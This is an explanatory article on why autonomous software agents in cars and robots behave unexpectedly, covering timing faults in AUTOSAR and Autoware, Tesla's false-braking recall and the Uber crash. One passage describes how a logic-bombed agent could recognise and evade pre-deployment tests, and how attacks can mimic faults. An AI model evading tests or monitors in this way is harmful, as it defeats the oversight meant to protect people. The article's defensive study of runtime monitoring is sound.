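# Why autonomous smart agents behave unexpectedly, and how accidents are mistaken for attacks

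## What smart agents are and why they may behave unexpectedly

A smart agent is a software component that makes control decisions for a larger machine, called its host system, and that may learn or receive updates while in use. The host system can be a car, a robot, a power plant, or a computer network. A simple example of a smart agent is a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and that the manufacturer can update over the air. Smart agents sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the people who run the host system then have to work out whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

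In 2019, Cioroaica, Di Giandomenico and colleagues discussed this problem in *Towards Runtime Monitoring for malicious behaviors detection in Smart Ecosystems*, using an example from motorway driving. A car downloads a smart agent that helps it join a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive together to save fuel. Different suppliers provide the hardware and the software. Developers send updates while the cars are on the road, and vehicles move from one platoon to another.

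A system of this kind is open, meaning that it accepts new components and partners from other suppliers while it is running. The engineers of a conventional brake controller know every part in advance and test the parts together under specified conditions before shipping it. Nobody can do that for a platoon, because a particular combination of car, agent and neighbouring lorry may exist for the first time on the motorway. Suppliers who share the platoon's goal may also have competing goals that they do not declare, as Cioroaica and colleagues point out.

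### Five reasons that involve no malice

An agent that runs on unfamiliar hardware alongside unfamiliar software can behave unexpectedly even when nobody intends harm. Cioroaica and colleagues give five reasons for this. The driving examples here are illustrations, not reported incidents.

1. Hardware timing. The agent meets a hardware platform for the first time, and a mismatch in timing between the two changes the results. On a car with a slower computer, camera images reach a lane-keeping agent a fraction of a second late, and the car drifts before it corrects.
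2. Third-party components. The agent has to work with other applications, some of them agents that the host loaded while running. A newly installed parking agent takes over the front camera, and the platooning agent carries on with an old picture of the lorry ahead.
3. A changing environment. The agent adapts to the conditions around it. In heavy rain it leaves a gap twice as long as usual, which puzzles the driver behind.
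4. A changed operating context. The host joins a different ecosystem, or works in a setting for which nobody designed it. An agent built for motorway platoons runs in a ferry queue and treats the waiting cars as a platoon.
5. Learning. An agent that uses machine learning may go on learning throughout its life, and its behaviour shifts as it does. After a month of commuting, a car brakes earlier at a familiar junction than it did when new.

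The list comes from reasoning about how such systems work. Cioroaica and colleagues offer no incident data for it and do not claim it is complete, so it is best read as hypotheses to check against real cases.

Their own label for the fifth class, non-determinism, covers two different things. Strictly, a system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same inputs and the same starting state. An agent that has learned something since last month starts from a different state, so it can behave differently and still be deterministic. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) points to a case of real non-determinism in language models, which pick their words partly at random and so answer an identical prompt in different ways. The difference matters when investigators reconstruct an incident. A saved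 copy of a deterministic learning agent, replayed with the recorded inputs, should repeat what it did. A copy of an agent that draws random numbers may not, unless somebody also saved those numbers.

### Overlaps, and the line between environment and context

The classes overlap even in the original wording. Cioroaica and colleagues explain the changing environment partly by the need to interact with unknown software, which belongs with third-party components. They explain the changed context partly by new environmental conditions.

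An agent's environment is the physical and technical conditions around it, such as weather, traffic and power supply. Its operating context is the setting and purpose for which designers built it, including the systems it works with. To tell which has changed, it helps to ask whether the agent's task still makes sense. Rain on the motorway changes only the environment, since the agent should still keep a safe gap. The ferry queue changes the context, because forming a platoon on a quay makes no sense even on a dry day with every sensor working.

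In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies of computers that sense and control physical processes, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between environmental uncertainty, which they found in 53 studies, and uncertainty about the runtime context, which they found in 45. The second kind concerns whether the system still operates under the conditions its designers expected and whether it interprets its current situation correctly. This makes their distinction less sharp, since a snowfall in a city where the designers never expected snow could count as either kind.

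Causes of unexpected behavior also combine. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, hold that the sources of uncertainty in such systems hardly ever occur independently and that their effects often compound. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues describe a server that runs a language model. The requests it receives vary in length, and the random choice of words makes the answers vary in length too. Together these produce longer delays than either would alone. Someone who measured only the delays would classify this as a timing problem, although it is partly caused by the model's randomness.

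### What the five classes leave out

Self-adaptive systems are systems that change their own configuration while running, and researchers in that field have been classifying sources of uncertainty for more than a decade. Their lists are longer. Weyns and colleagues name fifteen sources in four groups, which match the five classes only in part:

| Group | Sources of uncertainty | Nearest of the five classes |
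|---|---|---|
| System | simplifying assumptions, model drift, incompleteness, future parameter values, adaptation functions, automatic learning, decentralisation | learning |
| Goals | eliciting requirements, specifying goals, future goal changes | none |
| Context | execution context, noise in sensing, different sources of information | changing environment, changed operating context |
| Human | human in the loop, multiple ownership | third-party components |

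*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, 2025) reports another grouping with six categories: models, adaptation functions, goals, environment, resources and the managed system. Goals and models are again separate categories.

The five classes leave out goals and human operators, and both omissions matter in practice. If a fleet operator never decided whether a platoon should save fuel or time, an agent that follows a slow lorry looks broken to one person and correct to another. A driver who grabs the wheel for a second leaves a kink in the car's path that the agent did not cause.

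Faulty models are the most awkward gap. An observer judges an agent against a model of what it should do, and that model can be wrong. Khan and colleagues cite work on digital twins, simplified executable models fed with live data, which found that they grow inaccurate as the physical system changes. An alarm may then go off even though the agent is doing its job. The five classes improve on the longer list in one respect, because they cover hardware timing, which is missing from the fifteen sources. Khan and colleagues found timing, together with communication and network problems, in 40 of their 186 studies.

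Uncertainty is different from deviation. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) asked 53 researchers what uncertainty means. Twenty-five defined it as a lack of knowledge and only four as a deviation from expected behaviour. The broad classifications mostly list what designers and systems do not know, whereas the five classes concern what an agent then does.

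### Faults, deviations, attacks and logic bombs

Computer engineers began work in 1980 on a common vocabulary for things going wrong, when two professional bodies formed a joint committee on terminology. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) expanded and refined that vocabulary. It defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. If a scratched lens puts the wrong distance into a vehicle's computer and the vehicle brakes late, the scratch is the fault, the wrong distance is the error and the late braking is the failure. As "adjudged or hypothesized" implies, calling something a fault is a judgement about causes, and it can be wrong.

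A deviation is any difference between what an agent does and what observers expected from its specification, a model or its past record. A deviation need not be a failure. A car that learns to brake earlier deviates, but may be safer as a result. An agent can also follow its specification exactly and still fail because, as Avizienis and colleagues note, the specification may not properly describe what the system was for.

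In this vocabulary, a fault is malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm, and an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. Avizienis and colleagues divide nonmalicious faults into mistakes, which people make without realizing it, and deliberate but bad decisions, which are often trade-offs to improve performance or reduce cost. Writers who contrast "faults" with "attacks" use "fault" only for nonmalicious causes.

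A logic bomb is code that stays inactive until a chosen condition is met and then changes the system's behaviour. The *logic bomb* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adds that someone inserts the code intentionally and that the function it triggers is malicious. If a supplier's own programmer plants one during development, the fault is malicious but not strictly external. Malicious behaviour is a broader term for any deviation that somebody built in or triggered on purpose to cause harm or gain an advantage.

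### An agent that sometimes ignores pedestrians

Cioroaica and colleagues describe a hypothetical downloaded agent that controls a car and occasionally fails to detect pedestrians at a crossing. They suggest the cause could be a logic bomb that stays dormant in the host until some event or condition triggers it.

Tests before the agent gets control of the car can miss this by chance. Suppose the agent ignores pedestrians at one crossing in 100,000, at random. A test with 10,000 crossings would catch it with a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10 per cent, while a million crossings would almost certainly expose it. But a logic bomb can also go off on a set date. If that date is next spring, even ten million crossings this autumn would not reveal it.

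The trigger may not exist at the time of the test, since components that arrive on the host later can supply it. Malicious code may also recognise the test. Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022), in *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*, observe that a simulation running faster than real time puts software into the same state more often than real operation would, and that the software could notice this. The 2019 paper therefore proposes to keep checking the agent while it runs, by comparing it with a digital twin.

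However, a dormant fault may be either accidental or deliberate. According to Avizienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large and complex software after development are elusive, meaning that they become active only under rare and intricate combinations of internal state and external requests, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. An accidental bug can therefore stay dormant for years until one such combination triggers it.

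### What an observer can see

Suppose a car did not slow down for a woman on a crossing, and an engineer has a full record of the camera images that went into the agent, the braking commands that came out, and the time of each. A logic bomb would explain the failure, but so would late images, a parking agent that held on to the camera, low sun, a style of crossing from a country the designers never considered, or something the agent learned the night before. The record supports some of these explanations better than others, since timestamps would show late images and low sun would be visible in the pictures, but an attacker can delay images too. An outside observer has only the inputs, outputs and timing, whereas whether the failure was malicious depends on who wrote or triggered the behaviour and why.

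Faults and attacks are also hard to tell apart in physical plants. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) notes that an adversary can design an attack to mimic a fault, or coordinate a series of faults. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026), which deals with distributed energy systems, attributes the inaccuracy of earlier methods to their reliance on physical laws and measurements. It analyses computer logs alongside the measurements and tests this approach on five case studies that include false data, system faults and memory corruption. Logs help show how a behaviour arose, but they do not record a motive.

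Learning makes the problem worse, because people want a learning agent to change its behaviour. Cioroaica and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an ongoing adaptation may be an improvement or a malicious deviation. They added that engineers did not yet have a way to tell trusted occasional adaptations in collaborating robots from occasional failures that somebody had planted.

### Cause, intent and danger

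Three questions about a deviation are easily confused: what caused it, whether anyone intended it, and whether it is dangerous. Knowing the answer to one helps little in answering the others. Late camera images can kill someone even though nobody intended harm, while a logic bomb that puts a rude message on the dashboard is malicious but nearly harmless. In their taxonomy, Avizienis and colleagues grade failures by their consequences, such as danger to human life, and separately classify faults by their origin and the aims of the people behind them.

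Intent is not a simple yes or no either, because a deliberate act can cause unintended harm. For example, an engineer who lowers the camera's frame rate to save money on the processor may cause the system to miss the pedestrian.

Danger usually has to be dealt with before anyone knows its cause. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) describes a car that comes close to another vehicle which may be misbehaving, either through a fault or on purpose. The car has to keep clear in both cases because the vehicles could collide. Whether the misbehaviour was deliberate matters afterwards, when someone has to choose a remedy. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that attacks and faults may have almost the same symptoms but should be handled differently. For example, replacing a working camera won't remove a logic bomb from the car, and spending a month looking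 for an intruder won't fix a slow computer.

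## Hardware timing: lost video frames in a brake assistant and false braking in Teslas

Hardware timing is the least visible of the five innocent causes because an agent's results can change while its code and inputs stay the same. A well-documented case comes from AUTOSAR, a consortium that writes software standards for the car industry. Its older Classic Platform handles simple control tasks with strict time limits. The newer Adaptive Platform is for driver assistance and automated driving, which need more computing power and software that can change during a car's life. Components on the Adaptive Platform find each other while running and exchange messages through middleware, a layer of software between the applications and the network.

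*Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2020) showed that the Adaptive AUTOSAR platform does not guarantee the same result for the same inputs.

### One program, four answers

The paper's smallest example has a server that stores a number and a client that makes three calls in a row to set the number, add to it, and read it back. The client can print any of four values, although a programmer reading the lines in order would expect it to print 3.

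The client does not wait for one call to finish before it makes the next. On the server's side, each call gets its own thread, a strand of a program that can run alongside others, and the operating system's scheduler decides which thread goes first. The server prevents two calls from changing the number at the same moment, but nothing keeps the calls in order. Suppose the number starts at 0, and the client sets it to 1 and then adds 2. The printed value depends on the order in which the server handles the calls:

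| Order of the calls | Value printed |
|---|---|
| set, add, read | 3 |
| add, set, read | 1 |
| set, read, add | 1 |
| add, read, set | 2 |
| read first, the others in either order | 0 |

On a fast, idle computer, the calls may nearly always run in the order the programmer wrote them, but the same code may often run them in a different order on a slower or busier computer.

A careful programmer can make the client wait for each reply or restrict the server to one thread, but either choice may make the application too slow. Menard and colleagues point out that the problem is also much harder to spot in a real application than in a dozen lines. They found two more gaps in the platform, both unrelated to threads inside a component. When two clients call the same component, it may process the calls in either order. The standard also does not require messages between two components to arrive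 in the order they were sent, and even a network that keeps them in order delivers them after an unpredictable delay.

### The brake assistant

AUTOSAR publishes demonstration software for the Adaptive Platform, and its most realistic application is a brake assistant. Nobody designed it for use on the road, but it works the way a real one might. Five components form a chain across two computer boards:

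1. Video Provider, alone on the first board, sends a camera frame about every 50 milliseconds, or 20 frames a second.
2. Video Adapter receives the frames on the second board.
3. Preprocessing marks the lane in which the car is travelling.
4. Computer Vision combines the lane with the original frame, finds vehicles in the lane and estimates their distance.
5. EBA, the emergency brake assistant proper, decides whether to brake.

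The operating system wakes each component every 50 milliseconds. The component then reads an input buffer that holds one item. If a new item arrives before the component has read the old one, the new one overwrites it. If the buffer is empty, the component waits for its next turn without reporting anything.

Suppose, for example, that a component reads its buffer at 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds, and frames are due at the same times but arrive a millisecond early or late. Frame A arrives at 49, and the component reads it at 50. Frame B arrives at 101, after the component has checked the buffer at 100 and found it empty. Frame C arrives at 149 and overwrites B, so the component reads C at 150 and never reads B. If the component had read the buffer at 75, 125 and 175 instead, it would have caught all three frames.

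Computer Vision can also fail because it reads two inputs. If one is a frame older than the other, the component looks for vehicles in one frame using the lane from another.

Menard and colleagues added code that counts lost and mismatched data, and ran the assistant 20 times on two small boards that the demonstrator officially supports. Each run covered 100,000 frames, which takes about 83 minutes. At 20 frames a second, their error rates convert as follows:

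| | Error rate | Errors in 100,000 frames | Errors per minute | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 0.018% | 18 | 0.2 | 4 min 38 s |
| Mean of 20 runs | 5.60% | 5,600 | 67 | 0.9 s |
| Worst run | 22.25% | 22,250 | 267 | 0.2 s |

The error rate in the worst run was more than 1,200 times that in the best run, with the same code on the same boards. The kind of error also varied. Computer Vision dropped most of the lost frames in most runs, but in some runs the main losses occurred at Preprocessing or EBA. If the errors in the best run were spread evenly, a two-minute test would probably have shown none of them.

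Menard and colleagues suspect that the offset between the components' 50-millisecond cycles is the cause. It depends on when each component starts, which is difficult to control. The example above shows why the offset would matter so much, but they did not report a test in which they set it themselves. They counted errors in the data and did not measure whether braking was late or missing. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres between two frames, so losing one frame would seldom matter, but losing many in a row could.

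### Messages with a time stamp

Their repair attaches a time stamp to every message and makes each component handle messages strictly in the order of the stamps. The difficulty lies in knowing when this is safe. A component that holds a message stamped 100 cannot tell from the message itself whether one stamped 90 is still on its way. The component therefore waits until its clock reads

t + D + L + E

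before it handles a message. The symbols mean the following:

- t is the time stamp of the event at the sender.
- D is the sender's deadline, the longest time that may pass after t before the message leaves.
- L is the longest time the message can spend in transit.
- E is the largest possible difference between the clocks of the two computers.

A message stamped t is sent at most D later and takes at most L to travel, so it arrives by t + D + L on the sender's clock. The receiver's clock may be ahead of the sender's by up to E. Once the receiver's clock shows t + D + L + E, no message with an earlier stamp can still be travelling, and the receiver can proceed. That sum becomes the time stamp for the next step in the chain.

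For the brake assistant, Menard and colleagues set D to 5 milliseconds for Video Adapter, 25 for Preprocessing, 25 for Computer Vision and 5 for EBA. They set L to 5 milliseconds. E was zero, because these four components ran on one board and shared a clock. The delays add up along the chain:

| Step | D + L + E | Time since the frame reached Video Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing handles the frame | 5 + 5 + 0 | 10 ms |
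| Computer Vision handles frame and lane | 25 + 5 + 0 | 40 ms |
| EBA handles the list of vehicles | 25 + 5 + 0 | 70 ms |
| EBA sends its decision | 5 (D only) | 75 ms at the latest |

A car at 100 km/h travels 2.1 metres in 75 milliseconds. A chain in which every component passed on its result immediately would usually be faster, because components seldom need all the time allotted to them. But each component of the original assistant checked the buffer only every 50 milliseconds, so a frame could wait nearly that long at every stage.

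After the repair, the assistant ran correctly on the same boards. Computer Vision now requires a frame and a lane with the same timestamp, and treats a missing one as an error. The camera remains outside this scheme because the exact arrival time of its frames can't be controlled. Video Adapter timestamps each frame on arrival, and the order is fixed only from that point on.

This works only if D, L and E are large enough, and Menard and colleagues estimated them instead of deriving them from an analysis of worst-case running times. If Computer Vision needs 30 milliseconds on a crowded street, it misses its 25-millisecond deadline, and the decision for that frame may come late or not at all. If a message takes 8 milliseconds to arrive instead of 5, the receiver may already have moved on to a later time stamp. Setting E too low has the same effect, because a receiver with a fast clock moves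 on too early. In the repaired assistant, each of these failures produces an error that the software can detect and handle, whereas the original lost frames silently. Designers can deliberately choose a short deadline and accept an occasional detectable error in return for faster reactions.

### A car in forward gear that seems to roll backwards

Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, had the same weakness. It runs on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a toolkit that many robot builders use. ROS 2 components publish messages on named channels, called topics, and other components subscribe to those topics. *Xronos* (Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of Autoware that can park a car by itself.

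In that version, one component reports the car's gear on one topic and its velocity on another. A planner stores the latest gear and calculates a new path whenever a velocity arrives. In these tests, ROS 2 kept messages in order within a topic, but it does not keep them in order between topics. Bateni and colleagues sent messages in a fixed sequence: forward gear, positive velocity, reverse gear, negative velocity. Sometimes the last two arrived in the wrong order, so the planner's data described a car rolling backwards in forward gear.

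Bateni and colleagues ran each test 300,000 times. Without extra load on the system, a check for the impossible state passed 99.8 per cent of the time. If the runs are independent, the probability that 100 repetitions all pass is 0.998^100, or about 82 per cent. A team would need about 1,500 repetitions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. When Bateni and colleagues flooded the system with messages less than a millisecond apart, a rate they considered unrealistic for a car, errors became about a hundred times as common.

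An infrequent fault like this leaves developers with an awkward choice. If their software treats the impossible state as a real fault, tests occasionally fail for no reason anyone can find. If it ignores the state as a quirk of ROS 2, it will also ignore a car that is really rolling backwards in forward gear.

Bateni and colleagues moved Autoware to a system that orders messages by time stamp. When a central coordinator had to give each component permission to proceed, they found no errors in 300,000 runs, but the delay from sensor to command rose sharply. A version without the coordinator, which relies on waiting times much like those in the brake assistant, added less delay. It produced no errors when messages were at least a millisecond apart. When they came faster, the software detected the errors that occurred. The same group's *Risk and Mitigation of Nondeterminism in Distributed Cyber-Physical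 Systems* (2023) concludes that the ordering problem compromises safety in Autoware and complicates its design.

*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the suspected role of start-up timing. It reports 20 one-minute runs of a benchmark that imitates Autoware's structure, with 24 components and artificial workloads. Two of the components run on 100-millisecond timers. One produces data from a laser scanner, and the other plans the car's path. The data has to wait until the planner next runs, and the length of the wait depends on when the two components finished starting up. After the first five seconds, the average delay from scanner to command ranged from 2.8 milliseconds in one run to 87.4 in another. For three of the 15 pairs of planner inputs, the usual order was also reversed from one run to another.

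With time-stamped execution, the order was the same in all 20 runs, and the average delay in each run was between 100.8 and 100.9 milliseconds. The repaired system was therefore predictable, but its average delay was longer than in any run of the unrepaired system.

### Fixed reading and writing times in Adaptive AUTOSAR

*Modeling the SL-LET paradigm in AUTOSAR Adaptive* (Bellassai, Sciangula and colleagues, 2025) returned to the AUTOSAR brake assistant with a different remedy, logical execution time. Under this method, a component reads its inputs and delivers its outputs at fixed times, however long the calculation takes. The Classic Platform already supports the method. The paper added it to the Adaptive Platform and tested three variants on two Raspberry Pi 4 boards.

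*AP-LET* (Bellassai, Casini and Biondi, 2025) describes full implementations of two variants, which were also tested on a realistic car application. In one, tasks with the highest priority do all the reading and writing. This removed the variation both in when data became available to a component and in when the component sent its results. The other variant uses time stamps and removed only the variation in when data became available. That is enough to give each component the right data in every cycle, although messages still leave at irregular times. The tests measured variation in timing rather than lost frames, so the results cannot be compared directly with the 5.60 per cent.

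The standard itself has progressed less. In 2019 it included a "deterministic client", a restricted way to program a single component. This solved the problem of threads but not of messages between components. In *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective*, Haraldsson, Basu and colleagues (2026) note that later releases have dropped the deterministic client. In *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform*, Hegerath, Klüner and colleagues (2026) found that communication and execution on the platform remain non-deterministic in release R24-11. They also interviewed nine software architects at ZF, a large car supplier, about what such a platform should offer. The list of 33 requirements includes a way to set the offsets at which functions run. Neither AUTOSAR's Adaptive Platform nor ROS 2 supports this directly, so developers have to build the control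 that the brake assistant lacked themselves.

### False braking in Teslas

Timing problems have also affected customers' cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a software update that made cars brake for no reason. The recall covered 11,704 Model S, 3, X and Y cars running firmware release 2021.36.5.2, whose drivers had early access to a test version of Tesla's driver assistance software.

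The fault began when a car woke from Sentry Mode, in which it monitors its surroundings while parked, or from Summon Standby Mode, in which it stays ready to drive to its owner. One of two on-board chips sleeps in these modes to save power. With the new release, communication between the chips could break down as the sleeping chip woke. The neural networks analysing video on that chip then ran less consistently than the rest of the software was designed for. When other vehicles were nearby, this could produce negative velocity readings for them, which could trigger collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. The filing does not explain how the inconsistent running produced negative velocities.

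Tesla dealt with the problem within three days:

- Saturday 23 October 2021: Tesla released the update late in the day.
- Sunday 24 October: The first reports of false warnings and braking arrived in the morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, went back to an earlier release, or did both. By the evening, engineers had reproduced the fault deterministically, found its cause and written a corrected release. Tests continued through the night.
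- Monday 25 October: After the tests failed to bring the fault back, Tesla sent out the corrected release, 2021.36.5.3, and turned the safety functions back on in cars that had installed it.
- Tuesday 26 October: Tesla decided to declare a recall.

By the time of the filing on 29 October, all but 17 of the cars had the corrected release or a later one. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The main danger was that a following car might hit one that braked suddenly. The first response also carried a risk, since cars with emergency braking switched off would not have had its help in a real emergency.

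Cioroaica and colleagues describe hardware timing as a problem that arises when an agent first runs on a hardware platform. The Tesla case roughly fits, because the software release was new even though the cars dated from 2017 onwards. The brake assistant fits less well, because its error rate changed from one run to the next on the same two boards. An agent can therefore run without errors on its hardware for a long time and still behave differently after the next restart.

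### The same events to someone who suspects sabotage

The brake assistant made 18 errors in one recorded run and 22,250 in another, with the same code, boards and camera. An investigator could reasonably suspect that somebody interfered with the second run, perhaps by flooding the network or keeping the processor busy.

Restarting the system several times, with nothing else changed, would help identify the cause. If start-up timing causes the errors, their rate should jump at each restart and stay fairly steady in between, as the delays did in the benchmark of Teper and colleagues. Errors caused by an outside attack would not necessarily follow restarts. But an attacker who can delay the start of one component by a few milliseconds could produce a bad offset on purpose without changing any code, and the logs would show an ordinary start with unlucky timing.

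The impossible state in Autoware, in which a car appears to roll backwards in forward gear, looks even more like an attack, because someone could produce it by forging a single velocity message. Developers who filter out such messages as harmless would also hide the forgery. A monitor that treated every late answer as potentially malicious, as Cioroaica and colleagues propose, would raise false alarms whenever a processor was busy. Intrusion detectors that recognise a sender by its clock have to allow for similar variation in timing.

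The Tesla fault would have been the most alarming. New software arrived overnight, and by the next morning cars were braking without cause. Drivers heard the same chime and saw the same warning as they would for a real obstacle. A recording would have shown ordinary traffic going into the system and wrong velocities coming out. Because the affected cars shared one release, investigators would quickly have suspected the update, but a tampered update could have produced the same pattern as a faulty one. Like a logic bomb, the fault stayed dormant until it was triggered, in this case by a car waking from one of two modes.

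### Reproducing a fault on demand

Tesla's engineers could learn more than an outside observer because they were able to trigger the fault at will. This showed that a particular sequence of events was enough to cause it. When they repaired the link between the chips and tried again, the fault did not return. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the broken link caused the false braking than a correlation with the update would be, but they do not prove that every report from that Sunday had this cause.

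The second result is convincing only because of the first. If a fault appears every time under known conditions, even one clean test after a repair is good evidence that the repair worked. The Autoware fault appeared in 0.2 per cent of runs, so 100 clean tests would be very weak evidence of a repair. A team would get that result about 82 per cent of the time without repairing anything.

Many timing faults are hard to reproduce. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, based on the latest camera image that a detector has processed. In one run, the detector takes slightly longer than usual, so the planner uses image 2 instead of image 3. If the command based on image 2 causes a fault, the next test may use image 3 and pass. Developers may have to repeat the test many times to see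 the fault again.

Their remedy for ROS 2 again fixes the times at which components read and write. Huang and colleagues prove that an application's behaviour then doesn't depend on the scheduler or the computer, provided that each component's own calculations are deterministic. *RSLCPP* (2026) presents a software library that makes ROS 2 simulations repeatable across different hardware. Both help developers investigate a fault that has appeared in simulation. They help less with a fault that occurred on the road in a car without fixed timing, because the simulation repeats only one of the many ways the car could have behaved, and that may not be the way that failed.

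Reproducing a fault does not show that it was an accident. A tester who knows that a logic bomb goes off on 1 April can trigger it every time by setting the clock to that date. Deleting the code stops it, just as the false braking stopped with the corrected release. The tests at Tesla would have come out the same if an employee had broken the link between the chips on purpose.

The filing describes the broken link as a defect and does not mention sabotage. The circumstances support that reading. Waking from a parked mode is an everyday event and exposed the fault within a day, so it would have been a poor trigger for malicious code meant to stay hidden. To rule out intent, an investigator would have to check the code's history to see who changed the lines that broke the link, what the change was meant to do, and whether it makes sense for that purpose.

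## Third-party components: two braking systems in Uber's test car

An agent can also behave unexpectedly because it shares its host with another supplier's software. In one unusually well-documented case, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own automatic braking system, but that system shut down whenever Uber's software took control.

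The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software.

### Why Volvo's braking was off

Volvo's system, City Safety, warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes by itself if the driver does not react. The version in this car could also detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally while a person was driving, but it and Volvo's other driver aids switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. Volvo had given Uber the access needed for this.

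According to the NTSB, both companies considered the two systems incompatible, for two reasons:

1. Radar. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own radio waves, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals.
2. Brakes. The car's brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. If City Safety demanded an emergency stop while Uber's software was steering around the obstacle, nobody had determined which command should win.

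The public first heard a vaguer explanation in May 2018, when Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The two explanations are compatible, since a car with two uncoordinated braking systems could well behave erratically, but only the later one identifies faults that engineers could repair. After the crash, Uber fixed them by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority in which circumstances. Uber left City Safety on when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018.

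### What Uber's software did in an emergency

Uber's software could brake, but only within limits. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. Tempe police calculated that the car itself could brake harder, averaging 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which the NTSB calls action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the human operator had a chance to take over. No sound told the operator that the second had begun. What happened next depended on whether a collision was still avoidable:

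- If braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It had some reason to worry about needless braking, since its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

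### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg. The log of Uber's software gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object (lidar, a laser scanner) | standing still |
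| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
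| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the software detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | suppression ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | the operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to work out where she was going. It normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. It couldn't determine direction from a single position, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object while she was walking across the road.

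The goals made this worse. Several times, including at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, a label lasted long enough for some history to build up. Each time, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do. It had no corresponding goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had consistently labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

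At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the gap was closing, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much difference Uber's braking limits made at that point. The car was about 22 metres from her and would have needed about 21 metres to stop at 0.92 g. With immediate full braking, it would have stopped just short of her or, since brakes take a moment to act, hit her at a much lower speed. Within Uber's limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained, so even with immediate braking the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The one-second delay therefore mattered less than the limits and the preceding four seconds of wrong predictions.

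### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded. It used the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the videos. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

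Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possibilities, and nothing suggests that they were equally likely, so these results do not mean that City Safety had an 85 per cent chance of saving her. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. It took no account of how difficult it was to recognise her at night with a bicycle beside her.

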